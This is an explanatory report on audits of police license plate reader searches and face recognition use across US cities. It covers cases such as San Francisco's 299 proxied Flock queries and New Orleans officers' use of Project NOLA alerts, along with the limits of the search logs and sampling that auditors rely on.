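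Palo Alto had trouble finding a suitable reviewer. A newspaper investigation had found that hundreds of federal and out-of-state agencies had searched the city's plate data, although the police chief maintained that they had not received any of it. The council wanted the city auditor, the consulting firm Baker Tilly, to review the system. But Baker Tilly also has the system's vendor, Flock, as a client, and it recused itself, the Mountain View Voice (2026) reported. It offered to recommend other firms. The city instead turned to OIR Group, which has reviewed its police since 2006, and planned for results after the council's summer break. The review is to cover both the police department's practices and Flock's, including how Flock reports changes to its features.

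Neighboring Mountain View shows why that last item matters. According to the Berkeley Board's March letter, police there discovered early in 2026 that Flock had turned on statewide lookup on 29 of their 30 cameras without telling them. Over more than a year, more than 250 California agencies had run about 600,000 searches that the city had not authorized. A nationwide setting had also given access to federal agencies, including the Air Force. The Board said this took so long to discover because nobody was reading the access logs. The police chief shut down every camera on February 2, and three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

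The Board was arguing against a Flock contract when it wrote this, but Mountain View's chief said publicly that he had lost confidence in the company. Berkeley's police reported that Flock had acknowledged its permissive default settings were a flaw. Every Mountain View officer could have followed the use policy, and an audit of their searches would have found nothing wrong.

### Samples, records and publication

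| Review | Who decided what to check | Who held the records | Who published the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, full reviews | Inspector general | Police | Inspector general |
| Seattle, consolidated review for 2024 | Inspector general, through a survey of police staff | Police, and the sheriff for helicopters | Inspector general |
| Berkeley, first half of 2025 | Police | Flock, with police access | Police, in the city's annual report |
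| Austin, March to December 2024 | Police, with a check by the city auditor | Flock and the police | City auditor |

Who controlled publication made a clear difference. Seattle's inspector general could publish the 37 percent figure without the department's consent, while in Berkeley the department chose when the council would hear about the searches. The choice of what to check matters as much, because the Berkeley manager's definition of a permitted search largely determined the score.

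The records are the hardest to make independent, since many departments no longer hold their own. San Diego's privacy board concluded that there was no practical independent way to confirm whether anyone besides Flock and its authorized users had accessed plate data on the company's rented servers. According to the advice published by the City of San Diego (2025), the logs that police can see probably cover only their own part of the system, so the board recommended that Flock attest at least once a year that nobody else had gained access. The board called this a common and commercially reasonable solution, but it is still self-reporting, by the vendor instead of the department.

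Palo Alto's police now publish two reports that Flock generates each month, one listing every search by the city's officers and the other listing every search by outside agencies on the city's network. Residents and reporters can choose their own sample of searches from these reports without waiting for OIR Group. The reports still depend on Flock to record the searches and on officers to give honest reasons for them.

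## What plate reader search logs show

Palo Alto publishes its police search logs, but few other departments do. Reporters, lawyers and university researchers have obtained many other departments' logs through public records requests and lawsuits. These logs are the closest thing to a direct record of how officers use a surveillance tool, and outsiders reading them have found many forbidden searches that the departments had missed.

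### One search, thousands of cameras

Flock gives every police customer the two monthly reports that Palo Alto publishes. One of them, the network audit, lists outside agencies' searches. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), each entry gives the user, the user's agency, the date, the period searched, the plate, the stated reason, a case number and the number of networks and cameras covered. It leaves out the results, so a reader can't tell whether the search found the car.

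A network is one agency's set of cameras. An officer types in a plate once, and the software checks every network open to that officer's agency through direct sharing, statewide lookup, or nationwide lookup. Renton, a suburb of Seattle, listed 91 organizations that shared directly with it, but its officers' searches covered as many as 6,511 networks.

Each search is logged by every agency whose cameras it includes, as the ACLU explains, so a reporter in one city can find out what a sheriff in Texas was looking for. Most entries in a widely shared log can therefore come from outside agencies. Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland may extend its Flock license plate reader contract* reports nearly 8 million searches of Cleveland's system in less than five months. The city's own police ran about 1 percent of them, while the Houston and Dallas police together ran 9 percent.

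### What three states forbid

California's SB 34, in force since 2016, bars public agencies from sharing plate data except with other public agencies, which it defines as the state, a city, a county or one of their subdivisions. The state attorney general has told police that this rules out sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies. As ACLU and EFF (2025) wrote to San Francisco's police chief, the purpose of the sharing makes no difference. A separate law, SB 54, restricts the use of police resources for immigration enforcement.

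Since 2023, Illinois has forbidden sharing license plate data with police who are investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). Departments in other states must promise in writing not to use the data for those purposes. Virginia's law, which took effect in July 2025, allows plate searches only for certain kinds of criminal investigation. It limits sharing outside the state and requires agencies to report the specific purposes of their searches.

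| State | Main limit | Log column that could reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California | No sharing outside the state's own public agencies | Name of the searching agency |
| Illinois | No sharing for immigration or abortion enforcement | Stated reason |
| Virginia | Certain criminal investigations only, with limited sharing outside the state | Stated reason and name of the searching agency |

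The agency's name in a search log comes from the account, while the officer types the reason. California's rule is therefore the easiest of the three to check, at least when an outside agency searches under its own name.

### 1.6 million searches that nobody noticed

In September 2025 the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, reported that the city's police had given out-of-state agencies direct access to their plate data. These agencies searched it 1.6 million times in 2024 and 2025, according to the Standard's figures, as reported by Mission Local (2026). All of those searches violated SB 34 as the attorney general reads it. The Standard found only 19 marked as related to ICE, or about one in 84,000. Someone who searched the log only for immigration terms would have concluded that misuse was extremely rare.

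The access lasted from at least August 2024 to February 2025, so outside agencies ran roughly 7,500 searches a day, each logged under the name of the agency responsible. Anyone who opened one month's network audit could have seen police departments from Texas and Georgia in it. *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the city's Human Rights Commission later found that the police had not known that Flock had enabled its "Nationwide Lookup" feature. The commission concluded that the police had not violated the city's sanctuary laws, which is a separate question from whether they violated SB 34.

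Flock turned off nationwide sharing by default in California in February 2025, nine years after the law took effect, and removed the option a month later. The Civil Grand Jury in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, is a citizens' panel that reviews local government. Its report, *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), found no current sharing with out-of-state agencies in the county records it examined and credited most of the improvement to Flock's stricter defaults.

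### How an authorized user got around the rule

In May 2026 San Francisco's police found another 299 improper searches in their logs, going back to May 1, 2025. According to Zhou (2026), in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*, analysts had run them for about three dozen federal and out-of-state agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and the Oregon state police. The agencies' stated reasons ranged from homicide and kidnapping to theft and poaching.

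None of these agencies had an account that could search the city's cameras. The police had given access to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which pools information for law enforcement. SB 34 allowed this because the center is an in-state agency. The center let analysts from the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group based in Sacramento, use its access at night. The analysts ran searches requested by agencies that the law bars from access. The analysts had not known about the law, according to the police chief's account in the minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026).

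Flock's software has a safeguard against this kind of spread. If one agency shares with a second and the second shares with a third, the third can't search the first agency's cameras. But an employee of the second agency can run the search and pass on the answer by phone. The San Mateo grand jury calls this "side-sharing" and warns that the logs it reviewed identify the agency that searched but not the final recipient of the data. SB 34 is about who ends up with the information, while the software controls who can log in.

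The police could find these searches because the entries named the agencies that requested them. Analysts who don't know about a prohibition have no reason to hide what they are doing. This roughly matches the prediction from the research on front-line staff that many violations would be favors for other agencies and that people would type the reason openly. The logs can't fully confirm it, though, because a favor logged with a false reason looks like an ordinary search.

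Each of the 299 searches also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. That should have left at least 159,000 entries in other departments' logs. San Francisco's police said that no other agency had discovered the problem through an audit, but The Ark, a newspaper in nearby Tiburon, seems to have found traces of it two months earlier. In a review that Local News Matters carried in March, the paper found that neighboring Belvedere's logs included searches by the same intelligence center, with reasons such as "Spokane DEA, drugs", which refers to a city in Washington State.

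Ignorance of the law doesn't explain every search that local police run for federal agencies. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (June 2025) identified ten California agencies whose officers had searched on ICE's behalf, nine of them in Southern California. The Ark found that Beverly Hills police had searched 18,000 cameras belonging to 613 agencies because a DEA agent phoned and asked them to.

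### Illinois, Washington and Ventura County

Illinois's audit began after a Texas officer searched cameras in several states for a woman who had had an abortion. In June 2025, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced a review of data sharing by a sample of 12 local agencies, according to WAND, a television station. By late August, his office had found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras in a pilot program. Giannoulias called this a violation of state law and ordered Flock to shut off the access. Flock paused its federal pilots.

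In about two months, an outside official with the authority to demand records found a problem that the agencies using the system had not reported. A sample of 12 was enough because the problem was in how Flock had set up access, so finding it did not depend on catching one officer's bad search.

The audit is weaker evidence about the purpose of the searches, which is what the Illinois law is concerned with. Giannoulias did not claim that the border agency was looking for immigration information, according to MCAC's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* (2025), a news story on the website of Maryland's police intelligence center. Soon afterwards, his office found that police in Forest Park, a Chicago suburb, had shared data with the same agency through a Motorola system (Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing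 License Plate Reader Data*), so Flock was not the only vendor involved.

Washington had no law on plate readers when the University of Washington Center for Human Rights published its report in October 2025, but a state law limits local police help with immigration enforcement. The researchers asked 48 agencies for their logs and sharing settings and received records from 35. At least eight agencies had given the Border Patrol direct access to their networks. The Border Patrol had also searched camera data from at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it. In May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE".

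The researchers could not establish how the Border Patrol got into the ten networks. The departments might have turned on nationwide sharing without realizing what it did, or Flock might have given the agency access. The sharing settings did not settle the question, since Renton's list included no federal or out-of-state agencies but the Border Patrol still appeared in its log.

Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they had not known of the Border Patrol's searches until the researchers told them (Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*). Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight that had opened their networks directly. Five other cities refused to release their network audits, which are their main safeguard, arguing that the reports were not public records because the cities had never reviewed them.

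The logs of Kittitas County, Olympia and Mount Vernon contained no searches by the Border Patrol or by other police on behalf of immigration agencies. All three appeared to share only with agencies inside Washington. Kittitas County's log covered one month, and the other two covered seven months each. Renton had an in-state limit on paper that did not protect it, but such limits may have worked in Olympia and Mount Vernon.

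In Ventura County, northwest of Los Angeles, a "configuration error" by Flock gave out-of-state and federal agencies access to plate data in violation of California law, according to news reports that Los Angeles's police chief discussed with the city's Police Commission. Flock accepted full responsibility for this and similar cases. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body* reported that Flock also admitted its earlier logging was too limited to determine the cause of every case. A search log can show that an out-of-state agency had access, but explaining how requires a record of who changed which setting and when.

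### What officers type as a reason

The Institute for Justice, a law firm suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its plate readers, obtained two years of the city's search records. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the entries for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. The firm has an obvious interest in making the records look bad, but a count of entries is hard to distort.

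Norfolk isn't unusual. EFF examined 11.4 million nationwide searches from a six-month period and found that more than 14 percent gave only the word "investigation" as the reason. Another 22,743 gave only a dot, the Wisconsin Examiner reported. An officer in Waukesha, Wisconsin, had run nearly 400 searches with a dot as the reason, and the department corrected this after the news outlet asked. These figures support the prediction that officers would enter only the minimum the system accepts.

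Virginia's 2025 law was meant to prevent vague search reasons by requiring agencies to report specific purposes. WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (2026) analyzed 200,000 searches by nearly 150 agencies in the law's first months and found that vague reasons were still common. Some officers entered more specific reasons, such as "shots fired call for service C4318", which an auditor could match with a dispatch record.

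At first, some Virginia agencies also did not comply with the law's limit on sharing. WHRO found that they had shared data with 800 out-of-state agencies since July 1, and 20 of 159 departments said in a state survey that they still allowed out-of-state access. The head of the police chiefs' association said some departments had been unsure whether Flock had turned it off for them.

Officers often enter a poor reason for a legitimate search. On the day the Virginia law took effect, a driver in Norfolk fled from police and hit an officer with the car. Officers ran nearly 900 searches for the license plate. The reasons they entered included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "stolen", "inv", "NPD" and "123". A reviewer who saw only "123" would suspect misuse, although the officer was looking for someone who had just injured a colleague.

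Misuse is harder to detect when the logged reason is vague. A deputy in Northampton County, Virginia, ran more than 500 searches on over 100 plates for "suspicious activity" or "suspicious vehicle". The sheriff agreed that these reasons were too general but said the searches were part of legitimate drug work. His office audits its searches every month and has never referred a deputy for breaking the rules. That may be because nobody broke them, but the office can't establish that with audits that accept 500 such entries.

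Some officers openly enter a doubtful purpose for a search. EFF found police departments searching plates to vet job applicants, including ten searches by police in Little Elm, Texas, that covered 6,306 networks and listed the reason as "EMPLOYMENT". Officers probably won't stay this open. In text messages that reporters obtained, a task force officer complained of losing access to Flock because someone had apparently entered "immigration" as a reason and brought "undue attention" to the account. The ACLU says the abortion search in Texas would never have come to light if the officer had left out one word.

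### How many entries an auditor would have to read

San Francisco's police put the 299 searches at 0.005 percent of inquiries over the period. That is one in 20,000 and implies a total of about six million. Suppose an auditor picks entries at random and can always recognize a violation. If the share of violations is *p* and the auditor reads *n* entries, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 20,000:

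| Entries read | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 percent |
| 1,200 (100 a month for a year) | 6 percent |
| 20,000 | 63 percent |
| 60,000 | 95 percent |

A department that reads 100 entries a month would therefore probably report no violations for many years, even though the log gains about 300 violations a year. At ten seconds an entry, one person could read 60,000 entries in about a month. But recognizing a false reason requires looking up the case, and at five minutes an entry, the same sample would take about two and a half years.

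Tiburon's police have promised to check at least five outside searches a month, out of more than 200,000. The Ark judged that 16,029 of the 1.22 million searches in the town's log from July to December 2025, or about one in 76, were potentially illegal. At that rate, a random check of five searches would include a potentially illegal one in only about 6 percent of months.

A keyword search like Berkeley's avoids the sampling problem because a computer can check every entry, but it finds only the terms the auditor thought to search for. Tiburon's police searched for terms such as ICE, DEA and "federal", which The Ark estimates would have found about 500 entries, or 3 percent of The Ark's own total. Most of the other entries in that total named task forces or special units that include federal agents.

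Clustered misuse is easier to find if an auditor sorts the log by agency, user or plate. Clustering doesn't help when the auditor samples the whole log at random, because the chance of drawing a violation depends only on how many there are. Suppose San Francisco's violations all came from one of the 319 California agencies that share its data and made up a tenth of that agency's searches. Reading 29 random entries from each agency would then give a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. The auditor would read about 9,300 entries instead of 60,000 and would know which agency to examine further.

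Real violations do cluster. The sheriff's offices of Riverside and Orange counties ran 96 percent of the searches that The Ark flagged in Tiburon, and all 299 in San Francisco came through one intelligence center. An officer who stalks a former partner tends to search for the same plate repeatedly, which a simple count would reveal. The count would also flag Norfolk's 900 searches for the fleeing driver, but a supervisor could quickly clear those by checking the police report. No count would reveal favors if each officer did only one.

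Flock has removed officers' names and plate numbers from the network audits that California agencies receive, citing officer safety and the integrity of investigations. EFF and the ACLU contend that agencies now violate state law, which requires a record of both. A town can still count how often an outside department searches its cameras, but it can't tell whether one officer keeps searching for the same car.

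### Is 0.005 percent a small number?

The police have a reasonable case. They found the 299 searches themselves in a routine audit, cut off the intelligence center and told the public the following month. Many of the searches concerned serious crimes, and the police said that none mentioned immigration or reproductive rights. The 299 indirect searches in a year are also a large improvement on the 1.6 million direct searches by out-of-state agencies in the earlier period. Flock correctly pointed out that its logs made the discovery possible.

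But the percentage is the number of violations that named an outside agency divided by the number of all searches, including routine ones by the city's own officers. The police did not give the share of the intelligence center's searches that were improper, which would be more useful. The audit also began on May 1, 2025, after the period of direct access had ended. Police said that no out-of-state or federal agency had ever had direct access to the system, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Brian Hofer of Secure Justice, the group that took legal action over San Francisco's missing use policies, replied that 3,841 outside agencies had direct access during the period Secure Justice reviewed.

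Tiburon's log gives a more specific reason for doubt. It covers six months of the period San Francisco audited, and The Ark found potentially illegal searches in it by 41 California agencies, while San Francisco reported violations by one. Even the narrow terms Tiburon's police used would have flagged about one search in 2,400, roughly eight times San Francisco's rate. San Francisco may not share data with the agencies that made most of the potentially illegal searches in Tiburon's log. If it does, its audit probably used a narrower test.

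The Ark's test may be too broad. Tiburon's police chief objected that a search reason mentioning a federal agency does not prove illegal sharing, since local police can investigate stolen mail without sharing anything with the Postal Service. The objection is fair, so the true number of violations could be lower than either count of suspicious entries. But violations logged with a false or uninformative reason would make it higher, and those can't be counted from the log.

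San Francisco's police chief, Derrick Lew, admitted that the department didn't know which of the 299 improper searches had produced a hit or what information the analysts had passed on (KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*). The department therefore can't say how many drivers' movements reached another agency.

In September 2026 the city announced that every search must be tied to an incident number. The police will review their logs monthly, and the Department of Police Accountability, a city agency separate from the police, will audit the logs yearly. An auditor who compares searches with incident reports could catch some false reasons that a keyword search would miss.

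The log doesn't record when someone passes on data by phone or email. In Washington, the University of Washington Center for Human Rights cites a report by the blog DivestSPD that federal agents emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 asking for Flock searches, and that officers from several jurisdictions ran them. To find such favors, an auditor would need to read the officers' email as well as the log.

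## Face recognition limits that police got around

An officer who emails a photograph to another agency for a face recognition search leaves no search log in their own department for an auditor to read. Most evidence on whether police followed face recognition limits therefore comes from reporters who obtained such emails and lawyers who learned of a search while defending a client.

### Asking the neighbors

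San Francisco has banned its police from using face recognition since 2019. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that officers had still asked outside agencies for at least five searches. Two officers asked a fusion center, an office where several agencies pool information, to identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021. One of them also asked the police in neighboring Daly City. None of the five searches returned a match.

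The police had disclosed these five requests themselves, in a report to the Board of Supervisors that the ordinance required. The department's spokesman agreed that the requests broke the law and said nobody had authorized them. Internal investigators examined all five, but the spokesman would not say whether anyone was disciplined. The city imposed no consequences on the department.

Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, described another way around the limits, which would leave police with no request to disclose. He said San Francisco police sent "be on the lookout" fliers with suspects' pictures to other Bay Area agencies, which could run face recognition on the pictures on their own initiative and send back a name. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

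In 2020 the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center sent San Francisco police a face recognition lead on a man whom they then charged with illegally firing a gun. The police said they had not asked for the search and had identified the man by other means. The center's director said its analysts always share a match. That practice makes Boudin's account plausible, but it doesn't show that police sent out fliers hoping for a match.

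Austin's city council tried to rule out such workarounds in advance. Its 2020 resolution bars city employees from using face recognition or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger. But police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, used Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of images copied from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander police at least six times to ask for searches. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent them results without a clear request.

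One Leander officer ran most of these searches. An Austin detective wrote to that officer in December 2022 and explained that the robbery unit had passed on the officer's name. Nobody in the emails MacMillan quotes tried to disguise the request. These were again openly recorded favors, as the research on front-line staff predicted.

Some of the 13 results were useful to the police. "That's him!" one officer replied when sent an array of photographs, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old as the robber of a convenience store. He said he was innocent, but prosecutors cited a matching hand tattoo and a video of him in the same clothes. Both men were awaiting trial in May 2024. Austin's police said no one had authorized the searches and promised to review them.

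Clearview forbids customers to share their access with other agencies, but its software made results easy to export. In 2023 it told customers that it would restrict exports. The Leander officer seems to have pasted results into emails several times, even after that notice. Limits in the software can't stop users from passing on what they see on screen, whether by email or, as with plate data, by phone.

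### The approved route and the private one

For years, New Orleans officials assured the public that the city did not use face recognition. The ACLU of Louisiana then obtained nearly 50 pages of emails, dating back to 2018, in which city police asked the State Police fusion center to run face recognition searches for them. The council banned the technology in December 2020, a month after The Lens, a local news site, reported that police were using it, according to the site's *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020).

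The ban lasted about a year and a half. In July 2022, after a rise in homicides, the council voted 5–2 to let police use face recognition for certain crimes. In August it added what it called guardrails. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), police would send their requests to the fusion center and report every quarter to the chair of a council committee on how many they had made and whether an arrest followed. The first draft also required a judge to approve each request, but the council dropped that requirement after the judges said they did not understand the technology well enough.

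The rules deliberately slowed each search by requiring officers to exhaust other methods first and two trained examiners at the center to agree on a match. Police made only 19 requests to the center in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA facial recognition back on table for New Orleans police*.

Meanwhile, many officers were getting matches on their phones from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. It has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, and about 200 of them can recognize faces. The software compared people walking past with a list of wanted suspects. When it found a likely match, an app sent officers the person's name and location.

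The Washington Post exposed the arrangement in May 2025. According to Ars Technica's *New Orleans called out for sketchiest use of facial recognition yet* (2025), which summarizes the investigation, Project NOLA had claimed on social media that it assisted in at least 34 arrests since 2023. The Post could not verify that number because the city kept no count and the nonprofit published no full list. But court records and public data suggested that the cameras had played a part in dozens of arrests. The police department included none of these arrests in its reports to the council. At least four people were charged with nonviolent crimes, although the ordinance limited the technology to violent ones.

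The 34 arrests and the 19 requests measure different things. Still, the approved route clearly handled only part of the department's face recognition, and anyone relying on the official figures would have concluded that officers hardly used it. Even the federal monitors then overseeing the department reported the 19 requests, a count that could have been accurate and still left out the phone alerts.

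Police seem to have gone around the rule to save time. In a federally required 2023 audit, they complained that following the ordinance took too long and often produced no match. Ars Technica points out that a lack of matches could mean that the technology was poor or that the safeguards were preventing bad identifications.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automated alerts in April while the Post was asking about them, and promised a review. A police spokesperson said the department did not own or rely on Project NOLA's AI, or condone its use. The district attorney, Jason Williams, defended the network and compared a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbor who sees a crime through the window (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*).

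Comparing Lagarde to a neighbor is fair when he phones about a fight caught on camera. But a neighbor doesn't check everyone who walks down Bourbon Street against a list of suspects. The ordinance regulated that matching, which still takes place when a nonprofit owns the cameras.

### What the New Orleans pause stopped

After the Post's report, two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed changing the rule to let police use live face recognition for missing persons and for 49 listed crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The draft ordinance banned its use for immigration enforcement, but critics doubted that the ban would hold because a new Louisiana law made it a felony for local officials to refuse certain requests from immigration agencies. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the council postponed the vote several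 times and that Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025.

Officers continued to use the network in other ways. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained thousands of pages of police records and gave them to the ACLU. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, reports that in November 2025, seven months into the pause, officers were still emailing photographs to Lagarde so that the system could find suspects. One officer wanted video of a suspect wearing a particular bag before a robbery.

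The pause applied to automated alerts, and Wollenweber says the department never ordered officers to stop using the system. When Wollenweber complained about the officers in the emails, the department dismissed the complaints, saying that sending a request was not a "use" of face recognition. By that reasoning, the officers in San Francisco and Austin did not use it either, but San Francisco's police called much the same conduct a violation.

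The emails also contain some evidence that the pause had an effect. On November 5, Lagarde told a detective that a meeting with Kirkpatrick had gone well and that Project NOLA would soon be able to switch itself "back on" for the department. That suggests something was still off, although Lagarde added that the detective's own account was active again. In December, Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that police had regained access to the cameras but not to the live face alerts. Lagarde said any change to face recognition would depend on explicit city policy.

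It is unclear from the 2026 accounts how much use remains. Stanley concludes that it probably continues but acknowledges that the records stop in November 2025. *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, published in August in the opinion magazine Current Affairs, describes the face recognition network as still operating, which doesn't mean that city police still receive its alerts. The council never passed a law endorsing the arrangement. In August it again turned to quarterly reporting, this time for police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The earlier reporting duty failed because the department left out what came through Project NOLA, but drones that the police fly themselves should be easier to count.

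The pause never covered other agencies. Lagarde told Axios in September 2025 that Project NOLA was still sending matches to the Louisiana State Police and federal agencies, so a state trooper in the French Quarter could receive an alert that a city officer there could not.

### A fire marshal's search in New York

New York's police may use face recognition, but their rules limit routine searches mainly to arrest and parole photographs. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the current version of the policy, describes this photo collection. Searching pictures from social media goes beyond what the rules routinely allow.

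In 2024 detectives were trying to identify a student they suspected of throwing an object during a protest near Columbia University. A fire marshal, who investigates fires for the city's fire department, ran a picture through Clearview AI and helped the police identify the student. The search became public through the criminal case, which a judge dismissed in 2025, and the news site The City reported on it that July.

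Without the prosecution, a record of that search might have stayed in two officials' inboxes. The inspector general's reviews would not have revealed the search either, because the POST Act covers only the police. In the other cases, police got outside help from another city, a regional center or a nonprofit, but here they got it from another department of their own city.

### The rule that a match is only a lead

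Most departments that use face recognition tell officers to treat a match as a lead and to find other evidence before an arrest. Outsiders can't tell from search logs whether officers do this, so they have to read the case files.

A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people whom face recognition software had picked out, without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this went against the department's own policy. The Post had usable records from 23 departments, so about two-thirds of them had done this at least once. That figure doesn't measure how many arrests after a match lacked other evidence, because a department with one such arrest in 500 counts the same as a department with 50.

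The best-known victim is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches from a store. A Michigan State Police examiner had run a still from the store's security video through face recognition software, which matched it to an old driver's license photo of Williams. Police then put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video. The contractor picked Williams, and the police got an arrest warrant.

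The detective's lineup identification depended on the face recognition match. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, the software's top candidate is an innocent person who looks a lot like the culprit. The police then put that person in a lineup with others who probably look less like the culprit, and a witness who picks the closest resemblance will pick the same person the software did. The lineup mostly repeats the software's comparison, even though it seems to confirm the match.

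Under the June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a result plus a lineup that follows directly from it. They need independent evidence before holding a lineup. They must also train officers and audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

Similar wording has spread to New Orleans. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, forbids arrests based on a match and a lineup alone, and allows the lineup only if other evidence supports the suspicion. A reviewer can check the lineup rule from dates and documents, because the file should contain other evidence older than the lineup, but cannot check in the same way whether a detective "treated a match as a lead".

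Detroit's audit is a better test than any newspaper investigation because it starts with all the warrants that involved the software rather than the arrests that went wrong. A published count of bad arrests out of all those warrants would give the rate of violations, which the Post's figures cannot. However, the police conduct the audit themselves and can review only the cases in which somebody recorded a search, and MacMillan found that investigators around the country rarely mention the searches in their reports.

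### Breach or gap?

In San Francisco, Austin, New Orleans, New York and Detroit, someone outside the city's police department ran the face recognition search. Detroit police failed in how they used the result, but in the other four cities it matters whether the rule covered the outside search.

| What happened | Did the city's rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| San Francisco officers asked other agencies for searches | Yes, and the police agreed that it did |
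| Leander sent results to Austin officers | Yes, because the ban extends to information from the technology, even if nobody asked for it |
| New Orleans officers received live alerts | Almost certainly, because the alerts bypassed the required request to the fusion center |
| State and federal officers received the same alerts | No, because the city regulates only its own police |
| A New York fire marshal ran a search for detectives | Only in part, because the police policy doesn't govern the fire marshal |

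The first three are breaches. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that the New Orleans ordinance allowed some face recognition but not live recognition by a third party (Michigan Public, 2025). Austin's wording is about as broad as a council could make it, but officers still got results from Leander for at least 20 months. Better drafting alone would not have prevented that, because no one outside the two departments was reading the emails.

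The New Orleans draft policy covers "requests for and uses" of face recognition, so a department that followed it could hardly dismiss a complaint by saying that a request is not a use. The policy also limits access to the department's own trained investigators and to outside bodies with a written agreement, which Project NOLA doesn't have. Officers would have to log every request to an outside entity and name the lieutenant who approved it. But according to Stanley, officers reached Project NOLA through personal phones, calls, texts and emails. A request made on a personal phone would be logged only if the officer entered it.

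The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found police who said they could still use the technology. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, council member Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing" because the police were already using face recognition through the state, which the council did not control. Pittsburgh police say they do not use it.

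Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, worries more broadly that surveillance "by the community" will get around protections that bind officials. He compares it to police buying files on suspects from data brokers.

Federal agencies may soon give local police another way around these limits. In June 2026, NPR reported on a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to give local police face recognition tools (Anderson and Martínez (2026), in *DHS document shares plan to give local police department's facial recognition tech*). A council might never get to vote on these tools, as with equipment from federal grants. A ban on use would still apply unless it made an exception for them.

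### The searches nobody ran

All these cases came to light because something went wrong. If an Austin detective thought of emailing Leander but didn't because of the ban, there would be no document for a reporter to request. Investigations like the Post's can therefore prove that officers broke a rule but can't show how often they obeyed it.

Press coverage probably makes violations look more common among cities than they are, because reporters write about the cities where they find them. Within a city, though, the number they find is a minimum, since it leaves out phone calls and deleted messages. When the Post reported on Austin and San Francisco in 2024, 21 cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted for bans, according to the Security Industry Association, a trade group. Most of the others have no reported violations, which could mean that police obeyed or that nobody asked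 for their emails.

Court cases have a similar bias. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal disputes over decisions that involved algorithms. Not knowing why the decision had gone against them was people's main obstacle in only 7 percent of these disputes. Stewart warns that this reflects which cases reach court, because someone who doesn't know the reason for a decision may never sue. Among the cases that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system won 93 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent (one of 11 cases) for those who got none. Stewart attributes much of that gap to selection as well.

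The problem is worse for face recognition because prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about a search. Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney when the ban was new, said police were using the technology without saying so. Milwaukee's police stopped using face recognition in February 2026, but *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* (Blake, 2026) reports that older cases involving it were still in court in September, and that it was unclear whether the defendants and their lawyers had always been told.

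### Whether bans reduced use

The counts from cities with bans are low. San Francisco's police admitted to five requests over about four years, and the Post found about one result every seven weeks in Austin. A detective who has the software can run a search in a minute, while the Austin detectives first had to find out whom to ask. That inconvenience probably prevented many searches, but nobody has published a comparable count from before either ban, so the size of the reduction is a guess.

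In New Orleans, the cumbersome procedure probably did discourage requests to the fusion center, but officers had a faster substitute in the same years. A fall in official requests is therefore evidence of less use only if someone has also checked whether officers used a substitute.

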